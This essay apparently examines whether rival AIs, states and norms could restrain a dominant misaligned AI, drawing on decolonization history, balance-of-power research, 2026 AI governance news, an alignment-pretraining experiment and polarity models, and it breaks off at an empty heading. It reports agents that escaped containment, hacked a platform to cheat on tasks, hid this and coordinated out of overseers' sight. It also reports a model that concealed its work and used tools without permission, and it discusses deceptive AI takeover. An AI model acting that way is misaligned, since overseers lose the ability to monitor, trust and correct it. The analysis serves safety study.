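# Rival AI systems, states and norms as outside checks on a dominant AI

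## How outside pressure helped end European empires

An outside check is an actor or rule beyond a power's control that makes some of its actions not worth the consequences. Such checks have restrained kings, empires and superpowers. They now interest AI safety researchers because a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers and users intend, could gain more power than any single opponent. Its developers might then be unable to correct it or shut it down. Any remaining restraint would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from competing AI systems, from states it did not control, or from norms it had its own reasons to follow. A norm here is a shared standard of conduct that brings disapproval or punishment when broken.

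The end of the European colonial empires after 1945 is a well-documented precedent. People in the colonies did the organising and much of the fighting, but governments and publics elsewhere also made it harder for the empires to stay. How much this outside pressure achieved depended on what each empire needed and who could withhold it.

### Four episodes

After the Second World War, the Netherlands tried to recover Indonesia from a nationalist republic while relying partly on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, which also supported the colony. This made the United States a patron, meaning a stronger party whose money, protection or supplies a power needs. Dutch troops attacked the republic in July 1947 and again in December 1948. On 22 December 1948 the Americans halted aid to the colony, which had reached $61,790,958, according to a press report, NZPA's *Marshall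 Aid Halted*. Senators then proposed to bar new aid to the Netherlands itself until it gave up control of Indonesia, and by early 1949 the State Department expected them to win, as The Jakarta Post's *The inside story* (2024) recounts. On 31 March Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that economic aid was in grave jeopardy and that without a settlement there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for military supplies. Stikker answered that his government might then reconsider signing the North Atlantic Treaty, but Acheson did not change his position, by his own account in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949). The Dutch handed over sovereignty on 27 December 1949. Historians disagree about how much the money mattered. Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of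 Indonesia, 1947–49*, points out that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the seeming threat to stop it in December 1948 kept the Dutch cabinet from attacking. That is a fair objection to assuming that aid always gives a patron influence, though both offensives came before Acheson's much blunter warning.

In 1956 Britain needed dollars to hold the pound at its fixed rate of $2.80, which the Bank of England defended by buying pounds with its dollar reserves. The Bank tried to keep those reserves above $2 billion because it assumed that markets would read anything lower as a sign of coming devaluation. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and Britain and France attacked two days later, against American wishes. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton 2001) describes what followed as a currency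 crisis. Speculators sold pounds, the reserves fell, and Britain needed help from either the United States or the International Monetary Fund, where a large loan would also require American backing. The British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November. The Americans also wanted the troops out, and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said that support would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations." Harold Macmillan, then chancellor, was due to announce on 4 December that reserves had fallen below $2 billion. On 3 December Britain announced its withdrawal, and the same day Humphrey proposed that it draw $561 million at once and arrange another $739 million on standby. Egypt was no longer a British colony, so Suez was a check on an imperial intervention rather than strictly a case of decolonization. It is still the clearest of the four episodes, because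 Humphrey withheld support when Britain was short of dollars and offered it the same day Britain announced its withdrawal.

Resolution 1514, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 14 December 1960, had no such leverage behind it, neither money nor troops. Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored it, according to a British MP's written question in Hansard (1960), the official record of Parliament's debates. Its text, the United Nations' *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), proclaimed the need for a "speedy and unconditional end" to colonialism. The official United Nations roll call has 89 votes for, none against and 9 abstentions, in an Assembly of 99. The Netherlands, which had left Indonesia eleven years earlier, voted yes. The colonial powers risked losing their standing with an audience, meaning people or groups whose opinion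 a power has reason to care about. Here the audience was the newly independent states, allied governments and voters at home. Events in the days before the vote suggest that the colonial powers did care. Macmillan, by now prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower that he was "shocked" to learn the Americans would vote yes, and Eisenhower then suggested abstaining, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. By Macmillan's account in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, the American secretary of state had privately called the text a "nauseating document" but had planned to support it anyway. Five days after the vote, a British MP complained in Hansard that the country had put itself in "bad company" by abstaining with Portugal, Spain and South Africa.

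Portugal held on much longer. Some nine million Portuguese ruled about 14 million people in Africa, by the figures in the 1960s information sheet *Portugal in Africa*, and from 1961 they were at war to keep doing so. The United States could put pressure on Portugal, which wanted American weapons and diplomatic support. In March 1961 it voted for a Security Council resolution on Angola, which failed, and Rodrigues, in *The United States and Portuguese Colonialism in 1961*, describes the crisis in relations that followed. But the Americans used military bases in the Azores, Portuguese islands in the Atlantic, and their peacetime rights there were due to expire on 31 December 1962. Secretary of State Rusk (1962), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, warned that the bases were "the only lever" with which Portugal could hope to change American policy on Africa, and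 that it would use them to the full. The Lisbon research centre CEI-Iscte judges that American interest in the base always tempered Kennedy's new Africa policy. In October 1973 the Americans asked to refuel planes carrying arms to Israel at the Azores base, and Portugal's foreign minister suggested that they supply missiles for the war in Portuguese Guinea in return. His prime minister overruled him and let the planes through, according to document summaries in the US State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. The empire turned out to depend most on Portugal's own officers, whom no foreign government controlled. On 25 April 1974 a movement of army captains overthrew the dictatorship in 19 hours, and Revista IDEES notes that the coup surprised Western intelligence services.

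### Norms and power

Scholars dispute whether a changing norm caused decolonization or only followed a shift in power. The international relations theorist Robert Jackson argued in 1990 that international acceptance of national self-determination was a critical factor in dissolving the empires, alongside the strength of nationalism. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) cites him as a leading example of this view. Doubters can point out that seventeen African states became independent in 1960, the year of Resolution 1514, so the Assembly was in part recording a change that had already happened. Rodrigues quotes the historian David Gibbs, who held that the United States took up African questions "in response to decolonization, rather than as a supporter of it."

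The two explanations are hard to separate in the Indonesian case. Acheson told the Dutch that he was dealing in "hard political facts" and not in principle, but the main fact he reported was that the American public and Congress believed "the Dutch were wrong." The United States already had enormous economic power in 1947, when Dutch troops first attacked, but by 1949 many more members of Congress wanted to use it. On this reading, the norm gave Americans a motive to press the Dutch, and American money made that pressure effective. A norm seems to achieve much less, or at least to work more slowly, when no one powerful is willing to back it. Portugal, for example, kept its African colonies for more than thirteen years after Resolution 1514.

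### How often rivals stop a rising power

The United States was stronger than any of the empires it pressed. A power that is already stronger than each of its neighbours and still growing is harder to restrain, because they can stop it only by acting together. Many scholars of international relations have thought that they usually will. According to what Kaufman and colleagues call systemic balance-of-power theory, a state that threatens to dominate all the others provokes resistance from its rivals for territory, resources or influence. They form alliances against it (external balancing), and they build up their own strength and copy its methods (internal balancing). A multipolar world, with several powers of comparable strength, should therefore keep restoring itself, and a unipolar world, with one dominant power, should not last. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern exponent,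 thought this had held "through all of the centuries we can contemplate."

Most of the evidence for that claim came from modern Europe. Scholars had also drawn the theory from European history, so more European cases could not show that it held elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and seven colleagues (2007) tested it in other places and periods in a journal article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. Three of the nine also edited the companion book (Kaufman and colleagues), which contains eight case studies, including the Assyrian empire between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia, the warring kingdoms of ancient China, ancient India, the rise of Rome, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

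What one can conclude from the test depends partly on its rules. The researchers called a system hierarchical once one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to stop a potential master of the whole system, so an alliance with that state against a local enemy did not qualify. They also assessed outcome and process separately, which favored the theory because it could be wrong about the result but still right about how states behave if rivals tried hard to balance and lost for an unrelated reason.

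Kaufman and colleagues report that in their cases "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance." They use "hegemony" to mean one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and similarly concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory "cannot survive the combined weight of arguments and evidence."

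Kaufman and colleagues draw on earlier theorists to explain why states fail to stop a rising power. Much of the explanation is that stopping one is a collective good. Every state benefits, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a rising power has a strength of 10 and faces four neighbours with a strength of 4 each. Together they have 16, and they win. If one stays out, the other three still have 12, so each can tell itself that its absence will do no harm. If two stay out, the remaining pair has 8 and loses. The rising power therefore only needs to frighten or bribe two members into staying out. Once it has conquered one neighbour and taken over that neighbour's strength, it has 14, and the remaining three can't stop it even together, because they have only 12.

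Real states also face problems that the arithmetic leaves out. They often cannot tell early on which power is dangerous, or how dangerous it is. Several powers may be trying to dominate at once, so weakening one helps another. Distant states may prefer to join the winner for a share of the gains. Internal balancing is also difficult because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt influential people at home, who then resist them.

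The study does not establish that dominance is inevitable. Eight systems are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because they lay outside the European record, which is also evidence. They count a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it, so Rome at its height qualifies even though the Parthian Empire and the German tribes remained on its borders. They also describe conditions that favour resistance. Peoples with a strong local identity rebel more often and make an empire less stable. New powers can also enter from outside, as Russia and the United States did when they helped to block states that were trying to dominate Europe. The evidence does undermine confidence that rivals will combine in time simply because it is in their common interest.

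A state that failed to stop another's rise still has some means of protecting itself afterwards. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, describes the United States after the Cold War as the world's only great power, yet lists eight other states with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, even against the United States. All eight, including North Korea, have nuclear weapons. North Korea could not balance the United States in any ordinary sense, but it can make an invasion do the invader more harm than good, which is enough for an outside check.

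### Four conditions of an outside check

The successes and failures in this history differ on four points, and each can serve as a question to ask of any proposed check.

1. Independent capacity: is there an actor outside the power's control that can impose a real cost on it? The American Treasury could in 1956. The General Assembly in 1960 could offer little beyond disapproval.
2. Willingness: would that actor do it? The United States had ways to hurt Portugal throughout the 1960s and mostly preferred to keep its bases. In 1949 Acheson's own administration opposed cutting off the Dutch, and it was Congress that made the threat believable.
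3. Dependence or weakness: does the power rely on something the actor can withhold or damage? Britain could not defend the pound without dollars. The halt in aid to Indonesia touched a smaller Dutch need than the later threat to aid for the Netherlands itself.
4. Time: can the actor respond before the power has put itself out of reach? American pressure on the Dutch came after two offensives and could still matter, because an occupying army can go home. Once a conqueror has absorbed its neighbours, nobody may be left to press it.

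A power has reason to hold back from an action when *p* × *c* is greater than *b*, where *b* is what it expects to gain, *c* is the damage outsiders could do in response, and *p* is the probability, as the power sees it, that they will respond. Capacity and dependence determine *c*, and willingness determines *p*. Time matters for both, since a threat that cannot arrive until the power has become invulnerable adds nothing to *p* × *c*. If either *p* or *c* is close to zero, a large value of the other will not help much.

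Portugal's case looks less puzzling in these terms. Rusk told Kennedy that keeping the overseas provinces had historically been the primary objective of Portuguese foreign policy, so *b*, the expected gain, was very high. The Azores gave Portugal good reason to think that *p*, the chance of punishment, was low. Norms can raise *p* by making outsiders readier to punish, which is roughly what happened in Congress in 1949, and they can lower *b* when the power itself comes to value the gains less.

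The kind of relationship also matters. A patron is stronger than the power it supports and can usually do without it for a while. An ally cooperates with a power for shared ends and may need the relationship as much as the power does. The United States was both to Portugal, and its needs as an ally weakened its influence as a patron. A rival has no aid to withdraw and may have to fight or compete with its own resources. An audience with no other resources can only change its opinion, which works on a power that benefits from being well thought of.

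### The same conditions applied to AI

Several of these ideas have counterparts in discussions of AI. A dominant AI is an AI system, or a set of its copies acting together, with more power than any single opponent. Dominance and misalignment are separate properties, but most of the concern is about a system that has both. Dominance falls short of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. In the made-up case of the four neighbours, the rising power was dominant from the start, with 10 against 4, but it gained a decisive strategic advantage only when it reached 14 and its remaining opponents had 12 between them.

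Outside checks by force or rivalry have to succeed between those two points, while opponents too weak to win alone could still win together. History gives some reason to doubt that they will unite in time. For an AI, this interval may differ in length from the decades or centuries that ancient empires took to grow.

Checks that work through dependence could in principle last longer, because a power may defeat all its opponents and still need something from them. Conquerors need farmers, officials and soldiers, and Portugal's rulers lost power when their own officers turned against them. It is unclear whether such checks would constrain an AI, which may have no patrons or audiences and therefore none of the needs that made European empires vulnerable.

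## Who an AI depends on today, and how it could stop depending on them

Pressure short of force works on a power only when outsiders can withhold something it needs or when it cares about their opinion. European governments needed dollars, weapons and allies, and most of them cared what other countries and their own voters thought. A misaligned AI that had become dominant might not be open to either kind of pressure. If it were capable enough, it could supply its own needs, and if its goals had nothing to do with human approval, it would have little reason to care what people thought. People could then restrain it only if they could still damage it.

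*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how small groups could use AI to seize power, makes a related argument about human rulers. It starts from the fact that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." Soldiers can refuse to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove that constraint by doing their work. A dominant AI made up of many copies would be in much the same position as a dictator with an automated army, except that it would be both the ruler and the workforce.

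In 2026, AI systems still depend on people for almost everything. A system becoming independent would first have to go through a period when people could still withhold things it needed. That would protect people only if they noticed the danger and were willing to act.

### What present systems depend on

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until someone runs it on specialised chips. Its developer decides whether to train it further, release it or shut it down. Data centres supply the chips and electricity, customers and investors pay for them, and governments decide on what terms the developer may sell. The AI depends on most of these people through its developer, which is the closest thing it has to a patron. In one respect the developer is stronger than any patron of an empire, because it can retrain the AI. The United States could refuse Britain a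 loan, but it could not directly change how the British cabinet made decisions.

The developer keeps this power only while it controls every copy. Anyone who stole the weights, or downloaded them after the developer published them, could run the model on other machines, and the developer could no longer withdraw it. A model that copied itself elsewhere would depend on whoever owned the new machines instead of on its developer.

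Governments have been increasing their influence over developers. In the summer of 2026 the European Union gained powers to inspect models due for release there, restrict access to its market and fine the companies that supply them, according to a news article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a California congressman, was pressing for a US bill that would require AI companies to always have a working way to switch off, slow or suspend their models. Developers already adapt to such laws. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

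The summer also showed that an AI's dependence on its developer gives the developer little influence over behaviour it doesn't notice. A swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI had trained and set to work broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that they did it to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months before the hack and leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. OpenAI said that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads."

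After the hack became known, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. TechSpot notes that the company announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against firms that refused to slow down. The timing suggests that political pressure may have helped, though OpenAI's stated reasons were the attack itself and the "critical" cybersecurity capabilities of its forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that only days earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on.

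### Two models held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. It had expected a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, launched only weeks before, especially on tasks that the model handles without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the reasons, relaying a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services for things beyond its assignment without asking permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI wanted its models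 to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

The case looks favourable on the four conditions of an outside check. OpenAI could withhold the model and was willing to give up a valuable product, the model could not release itself, and the tests came in time. But GPT-6.1 Astra was nowhere near dominant, and OpenAI's decision worked differently from the American pressure on Britain over Suez. Britain withdrew because it could see the consequences of staying. OpenAI examined a finished product and rejected it, and there is no sign that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved any better because OpenAI might shelve it.

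That difference matters more as models get better at understanding their situation. If a model had its own goals and knew it would be withheld for failing a test, it would have a reason to pass, either by behaving well or by concealing bad behavior. Concealment was among the faults OpenAI had just found. So the dependence that lets a developer reject a bad model also rewards a model for seeming good. OpenAI soon tried again, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* covers the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

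Anthropic's decision came at an earlier stage. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Customers could keep using the existing models. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work.

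A model that does not exist yet can't resist being postponed, so it depends almost completely on the people who decide when to build it. Existing models, however, help build their successors. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

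Competition explains much of the caution about going further. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A rival developer can thus unintentionally weaken a check on AI, much as the Azores bases weakened American pressure on Portugal.

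Critics consider the delay far too short for the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. The group's forecasters estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

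A short, voluntary delay may not frighten the investors a developer needs. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading and the shares had dipped below their initial offering price the week before. Martin thinks the market is a strong incentive against slowing down, and AI shares did fall in September in the week when Amodei and the heads of rival companies called for a slower pace.

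### Promises by developers and states

Because no company wants to slow down alone, several governments have tried to get companies and countries to make joint commitments. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate." The agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

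Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Companies have made similar statements. OpenAI, for example, promised in a policy document to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop.

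These texts are addressed to the people AI systems depend on, not to the AI systems, and are meant to make those people readier to use the power they have. In the inequality *p* × *c* > *b*, they might raise *p*, the probability that outsiders respond. They add little to *c*, the damage outsiders can do, because a developer could switch off its own model before anyone signed them.

Resolution 1514 is in some ways a discouraging comparison. Like the Paris Call, it set a standard without a penalty, and the colonial powers that mattered most to its success abstained. The two countries with the most advanced AI companies have likewise not signed the Paris Call. But the 1960 resolution stated its goal explicitly, while the phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call lets each signer decide when outside testing applies. The British or UN effort might lead to a more specific agreement, but it would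 have to come while developers could still carry it out.

### How each dependence could lapse

**People who could refuse.** Officers could overthrow Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 because the regime needed them to fight its wars. Forethought describes how a government could remove this check on its power without intending to. During a crisis with a rival power, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, and there is pressure to deploy them quickly. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then obey illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

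The same could happen in offices and factories. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working around the clock. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots now cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once they are mass-produced. Robots would still need much better technology to match people at every task. If AI workers could replace strikers, a strike would no longer stop work. A ruler could eventually use AI to replace even the allies who helped him gain power.

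Forethought is mainly worried about human usurpers, but it also considers the possibility that their AI systems are secretly misaligned. A coup using such systems might succeed for a while, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves." The human plotters would have made this easier by removing the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, so the AI would take over a state that no longer needed them.

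A serious objection is that AI soldiers and officials might refuse orders too. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and it expects public scrutiny to push developers towards systems that obey the law. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and allow no single person to direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would restore some of the check that human personnel provide, but it would work badly if the systems shared a hidden flaw. Unlike human conscripts, who come from thousands of families, an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised models. Forethought also describes how a chief executive could order AI researchers to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, which would then build them into the generation after that. A misaligned AI doing the same research could pass on its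 own goals in the same way.

People can lose influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies needed workers and customers, while governments needed taxpayers and soldiers and had to give them something in return. If AI takes over this work one task at a time, each replacement may make sense to those who choose it and still reduce people's bargaining power. Losses in one area can also spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence laws.

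Voters would still have votes, shareholders would still own companies, and governments could tax AI production and share out the proceeds. But these rights would depend on courts, police and officials continuing to respect them after the people who held them had become economically unnecessary. A government funded by oil revenue can often ignore its citizens, and one funded by AI revenue might be able to do the same.

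Gradual replacement poses a problem for outside checks because, unlike a coup, it may never present an obvious occasion for resistance. By the time people wanted to switch the systems off, the dependence might have reversed, with people relying on the systems for food, medicine and pay. The cost *c* of a shutdown would then fall largely on the people who ordered it.

**Chips and energy.** An AI's dependence on people for chips and energy may be the hardest to end. Advanced chips depend on mines, chemical plants, makers of extremely precise machines and factories in several countries. Power stations and grids need fuel, spare parts and repairs. An AI that turned on people before it could do all this work itself would risk its own supplies, so even a misaligned AI has a reason to cooperate for a time.

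Some of these supplies give outsiders faster leverage than others. Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops its chips at once, unless the centre has its own supply. Refusing to sell new chips mainly limits growth and replacement, because chips already running can work for years. An AI would therefore need secure electricity long before it needed its own chip factories. It might not have to build power plants or chip factories if it could get a government to protect and supply it.

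An automated economy could end an AI's remaining dependence on people. Forethought considers systems that do physical as well as intellectual work, and that speed up research on AI software and hardware. Robots could then build and maintain power stations, factories and more robots. Nobody knows how long that would take, and building factories is slower than copying software. The order of automation also matters. If machines replaced soldiers and guards before the AI controlled its own energy, people elsewhere might know which power station to shut down but be unable to get near it.

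### Opinion as a means and as an end

Two kinds of concern can restrain a powerful actor, and they last for different reasons. A company that recalls a faulty product to keep its customers cares about their opinion as a means to something else. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend has nothing to gain from it and cares about the promise for its own sake.

An AI's current dependence on people gives it a reason to care about their opinion only as a means, because people who disapprove might retrain it, shut it down or stop paying for it. In the formula, their opinion affects *p* and *c*, but only while they can still harm the AI. If the AI cared about their opinion for its own sake, *b* would be lower, because it would gain less from an action that people condemned, whether or not anybody could respond.

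An AI that cares about people only as a means of escaping punishment could just as easily hide its misconduct from them. Hiding it would not satisfy an AI that wanted to deserve their approval. While people still hold power over the AI, observers may be unable to tell which kind it is, because both kinds have reason to behave well.

### An audience inside the AI

The no-audience argument holds only if an AI has no reason to value human opinion for its own sake. The way developers train language models gives some reason to doubt this. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, which is full of praise, blame, promises, excuses and shame. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Children also learn what others approve of, and many grow up to keep rules even when nobody is looking. An AI might similarly learn to care what people think of it, and still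 care after it no longer needs anyone.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They studied whether a model's training text about AI systems affects how it chooses to act as one. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

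The researchers trained one version on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the training. These documents, written as research papers, news stories, science fiction and other formats, described an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the misaligned action in one version's documents and the aligned action in the other's, often after considering and rejecting the alternative.

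The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while deceiving the people who evaluate it. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

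| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories of aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. After identical assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on stories of aligned AI.

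Stories of misaligned AI mattered much less. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the article questions and didn't change it on the textbook ones. After the assistant training, the model that had read them did better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Models evidently do not just become whatever they read about. A model choosing at random between two actions would pick the misaligned one half the time, so a score of 45% or 51% may reflect the lack of a firm preference more than an inclination to misbehave. A score of 9% is too far from chance to explain that way.

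The most encouraging part of the experiment for the idea of an inner audience is that no one threatened the model. Its choices changed because it was trained on different text, and it gained nothing by choosing well. This is some evidence that training on text can produce restraint that does not come from dependence.

The study is much weaker evidence about a dominant AI. The models were far behind the best of 2026, and Tice and colleagues could not test them on long tasks with real tools, so they measured what a model said it would do rather than what it did. They trained each version only once. They also did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, although the leading companies now rely on it heavily. Months of such practice might strengthen the habits a model picked up from stories, or replace them with whatever earns the most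 reward. In the study, the added stories also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more broadly.

The scenarios also tested whether a model would choose the aligned action, not whether it cares what people think. A model can predict that a good AI assistant would accept being shut down without valuing the opinion of the people who shut it down. The difference would show only in a system that people could no longer correct, and nobody can safely test such a system.

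Even an AI that valued human approval for its own sake might seek it in bad ways. Forethought lists persuasion among the abilities that would help someone stage a coup, and an AI with that ability could change people's opinions instead of its own conduct. It might also seek approval from the wrong people. Human writing includes work by people who admired empires as well as by people who condemned them. Colonial officials had grown up with human norms too, and many cared a lot about their reputations, but mainly among their own countrymen.

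An inner audience would be part of the AI, so it would not strictly be an outside check. To the extent that it worked, developers would have given the AI some human values, and the AI would be less misaligned than in the no-audience argument. That is possible because misalignment comes in degrees, and an AI with the wrong goals might still refuse to do certain things to people. But outsiders could do little to strengthen those scruples once the AI was dominant, so developers would have to instil them earlier, while they could still retrain the AI.

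## Scenarios in which rival AI systems make a deal

An AI that no longer needed people might still have to deal with another AI. A rival of similar strength could damage it, expose its plans or compete with it for chips and energy, even after people no longer could. That would help people only if such a rival existed and had some reason to take their side.

### One superintelligence or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that someone has built at least one AI that has general abilities, plans strategically and seeks power. Their "polarity problem" is the question of how many such systems to expect, since one may end up alone or several may survive side by side. Either way, they expect any survivor to improve itself until it is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

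Their simplest model depends on three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI's development runs behind the first's. Attack time is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended opponent. Defence time is how long the opponent needs to make itself safe. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defences. It will be safe 18 days after the leader is ready to act, so an attack that takes 6 days succeeds and one that takes 30 days fails. Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with averages and a margin of uncertainty. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, the leader is almost certain to end up alone. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence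 time, the chance that the leader ends up alone is about 0.3%.

A defender can be faster than its attacker and still lose, because it also has to make up the lag. Having many developers shortens the lag, while sudden jumps in ability lengthen it. Attack and defence times may also depend on how much each side spends. If the attacking and defending AIs each have the resources to find only one hole in the defender's software, they will probably find different holes, and the attacker will get in. A defender with enough resources to find and close nearly all the holes is much safer.

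The leader might also choose not to attack. It would have to weigh the value of ruling alone, and the risk that its rival will one day overtake it, against the consequences of a failed attack. If failure had no consequences, the leader would have reason to attack at almost any odds. Retaliation or a refusal to trade would make failure worse, which is the same reasoning as in *p* × *c* > *b*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that defence is also favoured when an AI doesn't know whether it is ahead, because it has to worry that someone else will strike first, and when it has many opponents, because it has to defeat every one of them to rule alone.

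Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences. Suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, there is a 90% chance that people will be at the mercy of an AI that doesn't care about them. If a hundred survive, about ten will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to join a coalition with them, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the superintelligences might also fight long wars with one another in which people are the civilian casualties.

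The thought experiment assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, so a hundred AIs might turn out mostly aligned or mostly misaligned together. The ninety misaligned AIs could also agree to exclude the other ten. The model leaves out such bargains, for reasons drawn from the political scientist James Fearon. Opponents may fight because each hides its strength and has reason to bluff, or because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. If a weaker AI made concessions, it would only help a stronger one that could still gain by attacking later.

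### Two misaligned rivals

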